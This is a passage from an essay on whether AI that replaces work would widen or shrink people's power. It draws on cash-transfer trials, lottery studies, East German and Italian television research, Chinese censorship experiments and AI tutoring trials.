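In the simplified version of Greenwood and colleagues' model, a wife using the old methods takes a job only if it pays at least 72% of her husband's wage. Appliances lower that figure to 48%. If employers offer her 20%, she stays at home even with appliances, though she has more free time. Whether freed time became income therefore depended on employers who wanted women's work and paid reasonably for it, and on laws and families that let women accept. A wage made it easier to leave a marriage only if the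 woman controlled the money and had a legal way out. Iran extended electricity to its villages very quickly, but few women there took paid work, probably because of social norms and because oil money made a second wage less necessary.

If AI replaces most paid work, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, the comparison with appliances fails. The washing machine did a housewife's unpaid work but not the paid jobs outside her home, whereas AI could do both. In the model, the gain from working falls toward zero as w does, and all the time that machines save becomes leisure. Schooling would also lose some of its appeal if Vidart is right that girls stayed in school partly because skilled work paid. A woman could still afford to leave a bad marriage if she had another source of income, but her free time wouldn't provide one.

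Freed time can also go into politics, and women have won political power without paid jobs before. American women won a national right to vote in 1920, when only about one married woman in ten had a paid job and few homes had a washing machine. Their success after decades of organizing is the best reason to think that people with time and no jobs could still influence governments. But the government had also just needed their work during the war. When President Woodrow Wilson asked the Senate to approve votes for women in 1918, he argued that the country could not have fought without it.

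## Cash payments without work

A woman can also leave a bad marriage or a bad job with money she didn't earn. If AI did most paid work, many people would depend on such money, either from a government or from a share of AI profits. Nobody lives on an AI dividend yet, but researchers have studied what people do when they receive cash without having to work for it.

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) describes an unusually detailed trial in Texas and Illinois. OpenResearch, a non-profit that Sam Altman helped to fund, studied 3,000 low-income people aged 21 to 40. A random 1,000 received $1,000 a month for three years from November 2020, with no conditions. The other 2,000, the control group, received $50 a month. The larger payment added about 40% to an average household income of $29,900 a year.

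In Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly paid every adult in whole villages. Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Basic Income*, compared three ways of paying:

| Group | Villages | Payment to each adult |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term | 44 | $0.75 a day for 12 years |
| Short-term | 80 | $0.75 a day for 2 years |
| Lump sum | 71 | About $500, in two instalments |
| Control | 100 | Nothing |

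Researchers surveyed the villages after nearly two years. By then, adults in all three paid groups had received about the same amount, so differences between those groups reflect when the money arrived and whether people expected more.

### Leaving a job, a home or a partner

The American recipients used some of the money to work less. Their employment rate fell 3.9 percentage points below the control group's, and they worked about 1.4 hours a week less on average. Their partners cut back by a similar amount. Excluding the payments, recipients' incomes were about $1,800 a year lower than the control group's. They spent most of the extra time on leisure and did not spend more time on childcare, exercise or improving their skills.

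The drop came mainly from people going without a job, and much less from people working shorter hours. Low-paid jobs may not let people cut their hours much, since 44% of those working at the start would have preferred longer or shorter hours than they had. An economist may count the lost output as a cost of the payments, but recipients also chose to work less, which they could not easily afford to do before.

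They didn't find better jobs, though. Their spells out of work lasted 0.8 months longer than the control group's average of 7.8 months, which gave them slightly more time to search. Their wages did not rise, and Vivalt and colleagues could rule out an increase of more than 60 cents an hour. Their answers to detailed questions about bosses, schedules and discrimination showed no improvement either. One likely reason is that the recipients were scattered among thousands of other workers, so no employer had to offer more to keep its staff.

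Whole villages in Kenya received money at once, and wages there rose. People in the long-term group worked fewer hours on other people's farms and more in their own businesses, while their total hours stayed about the same. But Banerjee and colleagues attribute most of the wage increase to the growing local economy, which needed more workers. Wages would not rise in this way in an economy that no longer needed workers.

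Reviews of smaller American programmes report more favourable effects on employment. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026) counts at least 122 pilots since 2017 and finds that employment rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points across 30 randomized trials with published results. Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026), a memo from a group that campaigns for such payments, concludes from more than 40 pilots that cash strengthens employment. But pilots that rely on surveys may miss part of any fall in employment. In the OpenResearch trial, surveys showed a drop of 2.2 percentage points, while employers' records showed a drop of 6.6.

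Lottery prizes come closer to permanent wealth. Golosov and colleagues (2023) found that American winners' households earned about 50 cents less for each extra dollar of unearned income, compared with 29 cents in the OpenResearch trial. Swedish winners reacted less, cutting their yearly earnings by only about 1% of the prize. So even people who could count on the money for life mostly kept working, though most other adults in their societies had jobs too.

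Over the OpenResearch trial, 43% of the control group moved, and the rate among recipients was 4.1 percentage points higher. Most stayed in the same region. Those who moved further didn't generally end up in places with better job prospects, but they may have wanted to be near family or away from a bad landlord.

The American payments had no clear effect on divorce or separation. In Kenya, GiveDirectly paid each adult separately, so a woman who left her partner would keep her own payments. Reports of domestic violence fell by similar amounts in all three groups, although the fall was statistically clear only for the lump sum. Perhaps husbands behaved better because their wives could afford to leave, but less worry about money could also explain the fall. *Fortunate Families?* (2023), a study of Swedish lottery players, gives firmer evidence that money helps women leave. Women who won were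 more likely to divorce in the first years afterwards, while men who won were less likely to.

### Training and new businesses

Before the OpenResearch results came out, economists forecast that recipients' enrolment rate in college or other formal training would be 2.5 to 4.4 percentage points higher than the control group's. The estimated difference in the final year was 0.2 points. Recipients in their twenties may have studied a little more, but older recipients, if anything, studied less.

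Recipients became more interested in starting a business and more willing to take financial risks. There was no clear increase in the share who started one, although the results don't exclude a rise of up to 2.6 percentage points. The businesses they started were small, such as T-shirt printing or a vending machine in an apartment block.

Kenyan villagers who received the cash invested much more. In villages receiving long-term payments, the number of businesses outside farming rose by 25%, and their profits nearly doubled. The lump sum worked at least as well, but two years of small payments had a weaker effect.

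Banerjee and colleagues explain the difference with a simple model. Suppose opening a shop costs $2,900 before it earns anything. A household that receives lump sums worth $3,000 can open one straight away (both figures are adjusted for Kenyan prices). A household on monthly payments has to save up by eating less now. Saving is worthwhile if the payments will continue for ten more years and help the shop grow, but much less so if they are about to stop. In line with this, long-term recipients put far more money into savings clubs, whose members pay in regularly and take turns to collect the whole pot.

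A secure income can therefore widen people's options before they receive any more money. But the new businesses needed customers, and they lost many of them during the pandemic in 2020. *Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the pandemic* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2020) found that recipients lost the extra income from their new businesses, but still suffered somewhat less hunger, sickness and depression than people in the control villages.

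### Voting and other political activity

The American trial showed no sign that money and free time turned into political influence. *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* (Broockman, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found no effect on voting or other participation. Richer Americans vote more than poorer ones, but the trial was precise enough to show that extra income alone did not produce a gap that large. Trust in government and support for democracy did not change either. Recipients came to see work as somewhat more important, although critics expect such payments to weaken the work ethic.

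Interviews described in OpenResearch's *Key Findings* may explain why. People avoided politics most often because they found it hostile or hopeless, though some said they lacked the time, energy or knowledge. Those who became more active often credited people they knew. One recipient met a politically active friend while volunteering at a health clinic and began going to events with her. Monthly payments can give people more time for politics, but they don't provide these personal connections.

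Other studies do find effects on voting. Geys and Sørensen found that lottery wins in Norway shortly before an election raised the winner's chance of voting by 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians in North Carolina pays part of its casino profits to every adult member. *Family Income and the Intergenerational Transmission of Voting Behavior* (Akee and colleagues, 2018) found that these payments did not change how often parents voted. But children from poorer families that received them were more likely to vote when they grew up, an effect that a three-year trial of adults would not detect.

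Who pays may also matter. Finland's government gave some unemployed people a basic income in place of conditional benefits. According to *Policy Feedback and Voter Turnout* (2024), their turnout in municipal elections rose by about 3 percentage points, even though only those who found a job gained any money. Dealing with less suspicious officials may have raised their turnout more than extra money would have. The American recipients were paid by charities, so they had no such reason to feel differently about the state.

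Since 1982, Alaska has sent nearly all residents, including children, a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil royalties. From 1982 to 2000, the dividend ranged from about $300 to $2,000 and arrived a month before the November elections. Loeffler (2022), in *Does a universal basic income affect voter turnout?*, compared Alaska with the other states before and after the dividend began. She estimates that turnout rose by 8.3 percentage points in the first election and stayed higher for almost 20 years.

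That is a large effect for a modest cheque, and there are reasons to doubt it. The estimate more than doubles, to 18.2 points, when Loeffler adds control variables. Only one state introduced a dividend, so the estimate may include the effect of anything else that drew Alaskans to the polls in those years. In November 1982, for instance, they also voted on whether to pay for moving the state capital. Loeffler also cites a study of an earlier Alaskan payment to older residents, which found that people who received it before the 1976 election were less likely to vote.

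Even a real rise in turnout doesn't necessarily give people more influence. If every group votes more, each group's share of the vote stays the same, and the government may still be free to ignore them all.

### Happiness that faded and happiness that lasted

In the first year of the OpenResearch trial, recipients were happier, less stressed and better able to afford food than the control group. Most of these gains had disappeared by the second year, and by the end recipients were, if anything, slightly less satisfied than the control group. Surveys and blood tests showed no improvement in their physical health at any point. The first year coincided with the worst of the pandemic, when $1,000 may have relieved more worry than it did later.

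The payments had not shrunk, and in the third year recipients could still spend more, work less and move more easily than the control group. They had more options but were no happier. Someone judging the programme by satisfaction alone would have concluded that its benefits had disappeared.

Swedish lottery winners stayed satisfied for much longer. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (2020), surveyed players 5 to 22 years after the draw. Large prizes still raised winners' satisfaction with their lives, and the effect showed no sign of fading. The prizes were larger than the American payments, and the winners owned the money outright. Either difference could explain why their satisfaction lasted.

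After nearly two years, members of the long-term group in Kenya were less depressed than the control group and rated their lives about a fifth of a step higher on a ten-step ladder. But they scored lower on "locus of control", a measure of how much people think their own actions determine what happens to them. Banerjee and colleagues write that the payments seem "to disempower the households even as it makes them happier".

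By most other measures these villagers had gained power, with more money, businesses and savings. They may have been right that they had less control, since a good part of their income now depended on a foreign charity's decision. Or they may have been thinking of how their village had been lucky in a draw. The survey results don't distinguish between these explanations, but they do show that people can be happier and have more options while feeling less in control.

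### Income that someone else can stop

None of these experiments comes very close to life on an AI dividend. The American payment was too small for most people to live on. The charities wanted nothing from the recipients and had told them when the money would end. Above all, recipients lived among people who still worked, and most could go back to work themselves. They looked for jobs more as the end approached, and the gap in employment narrowed after the payments stopped. In an economy that no longer needed their labour, they would have had no jobs to return to.

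The recipients also spent nearly all of the money during the three years. Economists often assume that people spread a windfall over their lives, in which case a 30-year-old would have spent only about 10% of it in that time. At the end, the recipients' net worth was probably about $1,000 lower than the control group's, and at best about $5,000 higher. Their extra options therefore lasted about as long as the payments, whereas a Kenyan who had bought a shop with her lump sum still owned the shop.

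Alaska's dividend has no end date, and Loeffler calls it guaranteed. The state constitution protects the fund, but an ordinary law sets the dividend. In 1999, when politicians asked to use some of the fund's earnings to balance the budget, 83% of voters said no. In 2016, after oil prices fell, the governor cut the dividend by about half. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that the dividend must compete for money like any other programme. Voters then elected a governor who promised to restore it in full, but the legislature has paid less than the old formula in most years since. Alaskans also have wages, so most could absorb the loss.

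The power to cut off one person's payments is more dangerous than the power to cut everyone's, because a general cut gives everyone a reason to object. In 1956 the United States deported Ephram Nestor for having belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s. It then ended his Social Security pension under federal law, although he had paid into the system for 19 years. The Supreme Court upheld the loss of his pension in 1960. In *The New Property* (1964), the legal scholar Charles Reich argued that as people came to depend on government for pensions, licences and jobs, officials gained power over how they lived. He wanted the law to protect such benefits almost as firmly as it protects a house.

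A rough calculation shows how much power a payer could have. If a payment has some chance of stopping for good each year, its value today is approximately

yearly payment / (interest rate + yearly chance of losing it).

At 5% interest, a payment of $12,000 a year is worth $240,000 if nobody can ever stop it. With a 2% yearly chance of losing it, the value falls to about $171,000. If joining a protest raised that chance to 20%, the payment would be worth $48,000, so protesting would cost the recipient about $123,000 in expected income, even if the payer never cut anyone off. Doubling the payment would double that cost. A larger dividend therefore makes it easier to leave a boss or a husband but harder to defy whoever pays it.

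Recipients are safer when the payer can't single anyone out. A rule that pays every adult the same amount helps, and so does a right to a hearing before payments stop, which the Supreme Court gave American welfare recipients in 1970. A company paying out its AI profits might offer neither, and its recipients couldn't vote out the board. Voters can replace a government, but a government funded by AI revenue would have less to fear from them, as governments funded by oil do.

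Giving people shares in AI companies would avoid some of these problems. An owner who distrusted one company could sell her shares and buy something else, while someone on an allowance can only hope that it continues. The owner would still need courts to enforce her ownership, as a Kenyan shopkeeper does. But a government could end an allowance by not sending the next payment, whereas it would have to seize property she already owned.

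## Entertainment and political passivity

The American cash trial can't show whether comfort makes people passive, because recipients were no more or less politically active than the control group. Studies of East Germany, Italy and China come closer to showing this, because in each country some people got entertainment or information that otherwise similar people did not.

### Western television in East Germany

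By the 1980s, 85 to 90% of East Germans regularly watched West German television. *Opium for the Masses* (Kern and Hainmueller, 2009) found that these broadcasts increased young people's support for communist rule. Many scholars had believed that the broadcasts weakened the regime by letting viewers compare their lives with those in a rich democracy.

Hills and distance kept West German television signals out of most of the Dresden district. Kern and Hainmueller used a survey of 3,564 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, conducted by an East German research institute between November 1988 and February 1989. The institute handed out unmarked questionnaires and collected them in a sealed urn, so people had some reason to answer honestly. About 32% of respondents in the Dresden district watched West German television at least occasionally, compared with 98% elsewhere.

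Comparing viewers with non-viewers would be misleading, because people who disliked the regime may have tried harder to watch. Kern and Hainmueller compared regions instead. In its simplest form, their calculation is:

effect of watching = (average support elsewhere − average support in Dresden) / (share watching elsewhere − share watching in Dresden)

If average support were 0.13 points higher elsewhere, for example, the effect would be 0.13 / 0.66, or about 0.2 points. This effect applies to people who would watch only if they had reception.

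The survey asked people whether they felt closely attached to East Germany, believed in Marxism-Leninism and agreed with how the state used its power. Watching West German television raised support by about 0.19 to 0.26 points on a four-point scale, after adjusting for age, sex and parents' occupations. This is equivalent to one in every four or five viewers moving up a step, for instance from "largely disagree" to "largely agree". Viewers were also more satisfied with their leisure options, by 0.4 points on a five-point scale. Kern and Hainmueller conclude that West German television mainly offered an escape from a dull life, which made the regime easier to tolerate.

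Applications to emigrate support the same conclusion, and they are serious evidence of discontent because people could lose their jobs for applying. Between 1985 and 1988, counties in the Dresden district without West German television reception averaged 6.0 new applications a year per 1,000 residents, while counties with at least partial reception averaged 2.8. In the town of Weissenberg, local officials who wanted to keep an illegal satellite dish told the authorities that residents had become more content and had withdrawn all their applications, but the officials had a reason to exaggerate. East Berlin residents could watch West German television, yet their district had the second-highest application rate of the eight in the study, so other factors clearly mattered too.

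The study's main weakness is that the survey covered only one district without reception, Dresden, so anything else peculiar to Dresden could have produced the same result. Kern and Hainmueller checked housing, pollution, health care and the 1946 vote and found Dresden unremarkable. They also got similar results from an earlier survey that included Greifswald, a northern town where most people had no reception.

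These checks don't settle whether television made viewers content or missing it caused resentment among people in Dresden, who knew that most of the country could watch. If resentment explains much of the gap, the study is better evidence of how people react when they can't have what their neighbours have than of how entertainment calms them.

The contentment did not save the regime, which fell within a year of the survey. Kern later compared counties with and without West German television reception and found no clear difference in how fast or how widely the 1989 protests spread. The Monkey Cage's *Did Western Broadcasting Help Spur the East German Revolution?* (2011) reports his conclusion that West German television did not play the key role that others had given it. If entertainment had made people much less willing to act, protest should have spread more slowly or less widely in counties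 with reception. But news of the protests may have stirred people up about as much as years of entertainment had calmed them down.

### Berlusconi's channels

Mediaset, the commercial television network owned by Silvio Berlusconi, showed almost nothing but films and light entertainment until it introduced news in 1991. A good signal reached about half of Italians in 1985 and nearly all of them by 1990. Berlusconi entered politics only a few months before the March 1994 election, which his coalition won. In *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*, Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2018) asked whether getting his channels a few years earlier than others had changed how people voted and took part in public life.

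Durante and colleagues had no record of who watched Mediaset in each town, so they calculated the strength of its signal from the location and power of its 1,710 transmitters. Towns with a strong signal tended to be richer and better educated. They therefore compared towns within the same small area and adjusted for the signal each would have received without hills or other obstacles. The remaining differences in signal depended mostly on which hills happened to stand in the way.

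Durante and colleagues report that a signal one standard deviation stronger, a typical difference between towns, added about 0.85 percentage points to the 1994 vote for Berlusconi's party, Forza Italia. The effect lasted until 2008. It is small, but it comes from only about three extra years of access. They estimate that without entertainment television, Berlusconi's coalition would have won 18 fewer seats in 1994, assuming its main rival had gained the lost votes.

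Most of the effect came from people who were under 10 or at least 55 in 1985, the age groups that watched the most television. The table shows other changes, in percentage points, among people of different ages for the same difference in signal.

| Age in 1985 | Interested in politics | Member of an association | Gets news mainly from Mediaset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | −14.7 | −10.5 | +3.8 |
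| 10–24 | +0.8 | +1.3 | +3.2 |
| 25–44 | +2.0 | −3.8 | +0.6 |
| 45–54 | +1.0 | +2.4 | −0.7 |
| 55 and over | −3.3 | −6.5 | +17.0 |

Only three of these figures are statistically clear. People who got Mediaset as young children grew up less interested in politics and less likely to belong to any association, including parties and unions. They also did worse on a numeracy test as adults, perhaps because television took time from reading and study. Older viewers showed no clear loss of interest in politics, but they became attached to the channels and later watched their news, which favoured Berlusconi.

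Early access did not reduce turnout in any of the six elections between 1994 and 2013. People who had grown up with Mediaset were less engaged, but more of them voted for Berlusconi, who owned the channels. For this dispute, that may be worse than passivity, because he gained influence over common decisions from an audience that had tuned in for the films. But in 2013 the effect on his party disappeared, and towns with early access gave slightly more votes to the Five Star Movement, a new populist party with no connection to Mediaset.

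The findings about political interest and membership are less secure than those about votes, because they come from surveys of much smaller groups. With fifteen estimates in the table, chance alone would produce about one clear result. Without viewing records, it is also hard to know how much television viewing produced the effects. Angelucci and De Sio (2023), in *The Cultural (Even More Than Political) Legacy of Entertainment TV*, instead attribute the Italian pattern to the lasting influence of the values and worldviews that the programmes presented.

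The fall in membership of unions, parties and local groups matters more than votes for populists, because people who belong to none of these groups have fewer ways to act together. A vote for a populist isn't in itself evidence of lost power, since the voter may know exactly why she prefers one.

### Free access and little interest

George Orwell feared a state that hides information, while Aldous Huxley feared a public that doesn't want it. In *The Impact of Media Censorship: 1984 or Brave New World?* (2018), Chen and Yang tested both ideas on 1,800 university students in Beijing, where the government blocks many foreign websites.

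They gave some of the students 18 months of free access to software that gets around the blocks. Nearly half of these students never used it, and almost none of the rest spent any time on the blocked foreign news sites.

For four months, Chen and Yang also encouraged some students in the free-access group to visit Western news sites. According to a summary of the study by Lantern, which makes software for evading censorship, students earned $2.50 for each quiz that required a visit to the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. The students kept reading foreign news after the rewards stopped. By the end, about 23% of the newly exposed students were paying for their own access, which Lantern says cost $4.50 a month. But Lantern also says the encouraged students spent only 3.4 minutes a week more on the main foreign news sites than students who had received access alone.

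Their knowledge and opinions changed more than those few minutes would suggest. They knew more about events that Chinese media had censored, expected slower economic growth, trusted the government less and were more likely to want institutions to change. When Chen and Yang ranked all the students on these and other outcomes together, access and encouragement moved the median student from the 47th percentile to the 55th.

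Chen and Yang doubt that fear had kept the students away from foreign news, because modest rewards wouldn't have made it any safer to read. They think the students had underestimated its value. The students' earlier lack of interest therefore looks like an adaptive preference, one that they had formed under a censored internet and that could change once they had tried foreign news.

This partly supports both sides of the dispute. The students had an option that many people would call a basic freedom, and on their own they barely used it. Someone who measured only what they could do, or asked whether they were satisfied with their news, would have missed this. But a few months of small rewards changed their indifference, which gives some support to the view that people will notice a loss of power once somebody points it out.

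But somebody did have to point the students to foreign news. Yang told the American Economic Association that people who want to weaken censorship must think about the demand for information as well as the supply, and tell people where to look. The students did little of this for one another. If one student read foreign news and knew about a censored event, her roommate was only 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. In Chen and Yang's simulation, censorship survives even if many more students get free access. But if all of them also get the encouragement, enough start reading that the news reaches the whole student population.

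About 3% of Chinese internet users regularly paid for tools to evade censorship. With demand this low, the government hardly needs to make evasion impossible. Chen and Yang note that it could disrupt these tools far more thoroughly than it does, but that many businesses rely on them.

The experiment is weakest as a guide to large-scale effects. It covered students in one city, many of the outcomes were opinions and plans, and the government had no reason to respond to a project of this size. The students' plans also suggest a limit to what information can do, since those who had read the foreign news were more likely to plan on graduate school abroad but no more likely to protest. Leaving China would give a student more control over her own life but do little to change the institutions she had come to distrust.

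### When comfort made people harder to rule

Entertainment can also lead people into politics, especially when a government takes it away. In September 2014, China suddenly blocked Instagram. Chen and Yang cite research by William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts showing that many users then found ways around the block and visited other banned sites for the first time. Most presumably wanted their photographs back, but the tools they used to reach Instagram also gave them access to the foreign press.

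East Germans also resisted attempts to restrict their television. When officials ordered the removal of a satellite dish that served 4,000 households in Marienberg, residents protested on a large scale, and even local party officials advised leaving it up. In August 1988 the national leadership gave way and allowed private dishes almost everywhere. People living under a dictatorship had organized and won a concession, though only over access to television.

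These cases suggest that comfort keeps people quiet only while it lasts. That offers limited reassurance about masked disempowerment, because people whose share of influence is gradually shrinking have no obvious moment to object, whereas the residents of Marienberg could see a dish being taken down.

News can also turn people against a government. *Sometimes Less Is More* (2019) found that disinformation in East German state media provoked a backlash in 1989 among people who could check it against West German television. In Russia, researchers found that access to the independent channel NTV reduced support for Vladimir Putin's camp. The effect therefore depends on both content and timing. The same West German channels seem to have calmed young East German viewers for years and then exposed their government's lies during a crisis.

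Growing prosperity has also raised political demands. In June 1987, after a quarter-century of very fast growth, South Korean office workers joined students in protests that forced an authoritarian government to accept direct presidential elections. They were far more comfortable than their parents had been, and that didn't satisfy them. But like the American women who won the vote, they lived in a country that needed their work. Workers went on strike at thousands of workplaces that summer.

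Media may matter less to protest than either side assumes. *Mass Media and the Diffusion of Collective Action in Authoritarian Regimes*, by Crabtree, Kern and Pfaff, examines the East German uprising of June 1953, which observers in both East and West blamed on an American radio station in Berlin. It finds no evidence that the station's broadcasts spread the protests, and concludes that social ties probably did more. The interviews from the American cash trial suggest the same. *How did West German TV affect East German protests*, by Crabtree, Darmofal and Kern, examines the 1989 protests and warns that researchers know too little to make broad claims about media and collective action in dictatorships.

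### AI companions and personalized feeds

If protest depends on social ties, AI companions could weaken it without mentioning politics. Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening may see less of the friend who would have taken her to a meeting. The evidence for this effect is thin, and the television studies are not a substitute for it.

In one of the nearest experiments, a four-week trial published in 2025 by Cathy Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI, nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT every day. Those who chose to use it most ended up lonelier and socialized less with other people. But the researchers had not assigned anyone to heavy use, so lonely people may have talked to it more. Neither this trial nor the other nearest experiments measured political activity, such as whether participants voted, protested or joined anything.

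Personalized feeds can change political feelings. In another 2025 study, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reordered the posts that about 1,250 users of the social network X saw for ten days during the 2024 American election campaign. Users who saw fewer hostile political posts felt about two points warmer toward the party they opposed, on a 100-point scale. This doesn't show that feeds make people passive, since people can dislike their opponents less and still campaign against them.

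The Italian results also suggest that the most important effects would take a long time to appear. The loss of civic engagement was among people who were under ten when Mediaset arrived, and researchers could measure it only after those children had grown up. Most children who now talk to AI companions are years away from their first vote. Older Italians became attached to Mediaset before it carried any news, so even a companion that avoids politics today might give the company that owns it political influence later.

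Researchers could test adults now, without waiting for those children to grow up. They could give a random group free use of an AI companion for a year, then offer half of that group and half of a control group small rewards for attending a few local meetings. Attendance after the rewards stopped would show whether the companion had made people harder to draw into politics, and whether the rewards were enough to reverse that effect.

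## AI tutors and advisers

Meta's promise of a tutor with a doctorate in every subject depends on the second step in the optimists' argument, that cheap expertise widens what people can do. An AI tutor might teach people things they will still know without it, or it might just do the difficult part for them, so that they lose the new ability when they lose the tool. Either kind of help would let a student finish her homework, so researchers can tell which kind she received only by testing her later without the AI.

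### Tutors that taught as well as people

In summer 2026, the company Handshake AI tested AI tutoring for the GRE, an exam that many graduate schools use to choose students. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani et al., 2026) reports results for 2,383 people. Each took a 27-question test, then spent an hour with an AI tutor, with a human tutor or watching educational videos on other subjects. They then took a second test, with new questions and no help. The 13 AI tutors were ordinary models, such as GPT-5.5 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, working from two simple prompts.

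Students with an AI tutor improved by about 6 percentage points more than those who watched the videos, or one and a half to two extra correct answers. Students with human tutors improved about as much. The gain with AI was 0.6 points smaller than with human tutors, with a plausible range from 2.2 points smaller to 1.0 larger. On the verbal questions alone, the results were too uncertain to call the two equal. A human tutor costs around $75 an hour. The cheapest AI tutor cost less than seven cents a session, and its students gained about as much as students with a human tutor.

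Students took the second test right after the lesson, so the study can't show what they remembered a month later. It also doesn't show that an hour with AI beats an hour with a textbook. A better GRE score helps a student partly by putting her ahead of other applicants. If everyone had the same tutor, scores would rise but graduate schools would have no more places.

A longer trial is more convincing about lasting knowledge. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) followed 7,200 students through whole terms between spring 2025 and spring 2026. Teachers of statistics, data analysis and similar subjects designed AI tools for their own courses. Some tools coached students by asking them questions, others set practice problems, and others played a client whom students had to interview. A random draw decided which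 of 55 classes got the tools at once and which waited a term.

Li and colleagues compared each class's results with its results in earlier years, using only supervised exams where students couldn't use AI. The AI tools raised the average class's scores by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move a middle-ranked student in a class of 100 past about ten classmates. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of 0.02 to 0.51. Course ratings did not rise, so a university that measured only student satisfaction would have missed the improvement.

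Li and colleagues think their tools worked because the teachers who designed them knew the students, whereas in earlier trials everyone had to use the same tool. This is a guess, because no class in the trial used a ready-made tutor for comparison. The GRE students also did well with models that nobody had adapted to their needs.

Cheap tutoring matters most where people have no other kind. The World Bank tested AI tutoring in Edo State, Nigeria, in mid-2024, using the older model GPT-4. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) describes six weeks of after-school English classes in public secondary schools. Vota (2025) reports that 800 students took part and that teachers guided their conversations with Microsoft's chatbot Copilot. Students in the programme scored 0.23 standard deviations higher in English than students who were not in it, and 0.31 higher on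 the whole test, which also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI. These gains include the effect of extra hours with a teacher, which the trial can't separate from the effect of the chatbot.

Among British pupils revising for the science exams taken at 16, those with an AI tutor also scored 2.6 marks higher on a test than those who revised as usual, who averaged 11.4. But *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports that 31% of the pupils never took the final test, and that more dropped out of the group without AI than out of the group with it.

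### Practice with the answers at hand

The best-known warning about AI tutors is *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), a study of nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classrooms at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. During four 90-minute maths sessions, one group practised as usual. A second group used a chatbot based on GPT-4 that would solve any problem they gave it. A third used the same model with instructions to give hints, which teachers had helped to design, without revealing the solution. Everyone then took a test without AI.

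KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that pupils with an unrestricted chatbot got 48% more practice problems right than pupils who practised alone, but scored 17% worse on the test. Pupils with a version that gave hints got 127% more practice problems right and did no better or worse on the test than those who practised alone. Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils had used the unrestricted chatbot as a "crutch". Knowledge at Wharton reports that pupils who used AI were too optimistic about how much they had learned.

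Current models rarely make the mistakes GPT-4 made in school maths, but a more accurate chatbot wouldn't necessarily have helped pupils who were copying its answers, and it might have tempted more pupils to copy. Newer experiments find the same problem. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomized trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. Participants given AI did better while they had it, but afterwards they did worse and gave up more often than those who had never had it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a survey of such experiments, notes that the harm was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints.

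Two experiments used the same model, GPT-4o, and the same 35-minute limit, but reached opposite results. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to write two short programs with Trio, a software library none of them knew. Half could ask an AI assistant for help or for the finished code. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) asked 211 undergraduates to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. The table compares people who could use AI with people who couldn't.

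| Study | While they had AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | About two minutes faster, possibly by chance | 50% on a quiz the same day, against 67% |
| Contractor and Reyes | Essays 0.34 standard deviations better | A week later, test scores 0.21 and essays 0.24 standard deviations better |

The results probably differ partly because the researchers gave people different instructions. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn, and rewarded them for good results. The students spent about as long learning with AI as without it, but spent a little less of that time writing and a little more reading and searching. Shen and Tamkin warned the programmers about the quiz but encouraged them to work as fast as they could.

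The kind of knowledge may matter too. A chatbot can explain how gene editing works, but people seem to learn debugging largely by getting stuck. The programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, thinks this is how they learned, since the gap in scores was widest on debugging questions.

Within each experiment, people who used AI to understand the task did better afterwards than people who used it to get the task done. Seven programmers who asked only conceptual questions took 22 minutes and averaged 65% on the quiz. Four others who let the AI write everything took 19.5 minutes and averaged 39%. Another four, who kept asking it to find and fix their errors, were the slowest, at 31 minutes, and had the lowest quiz average, at 24%. Among the undergraduates who used AI, about one in ten mainly had it do the work. Their first essays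 got better marks than those of students without AI, but a week later this advantage had disappeared.

These comparisons are weaker evidence than they look, because people chose how to use the AI. A curious student may ask more questions and also remember more. The same problem affects *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), in which people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.4 items a minute on their own, compared with 3.9 for people who hadn't.

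Outside experiments, many students seem to use AI to finish sooner. Cosyn and Kurd-Misto (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, examined 3.2 million records from an online maths programme owned by the publisher McGraw Hill, where they both work. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time spent on word problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, fell by 27% among college students and 31% among high-school pupils, but did not change among ten-year-olds. Cosyn and Kurd-Misto also conclude that students learned less. Their data can't rule out every other cause, but the differences between problem types and age groups are what one would expect if AI were responsible.

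### Business advice in Kenya

An adviser can be useful without teaching anything. A shopkeeper who gets good advice every week may not care whether she could have thought of it herself. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of AI advice in a study of 640 small-business owners in Kenya. They gave half of the owners, chosen at random, access through WhatsApp to GPT-4, which was instructed to act as a Kenyan business adviser. They then tracked the owners' revenues and profits.

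On average, the adviser made no clear difference. But owners who had been doing well before the trial did just over 15% better with it, while those who had been doing badly did about 8% worse. Otis and colleagues found that the two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice. They differed in which suggestions they picked and how they carried them out.

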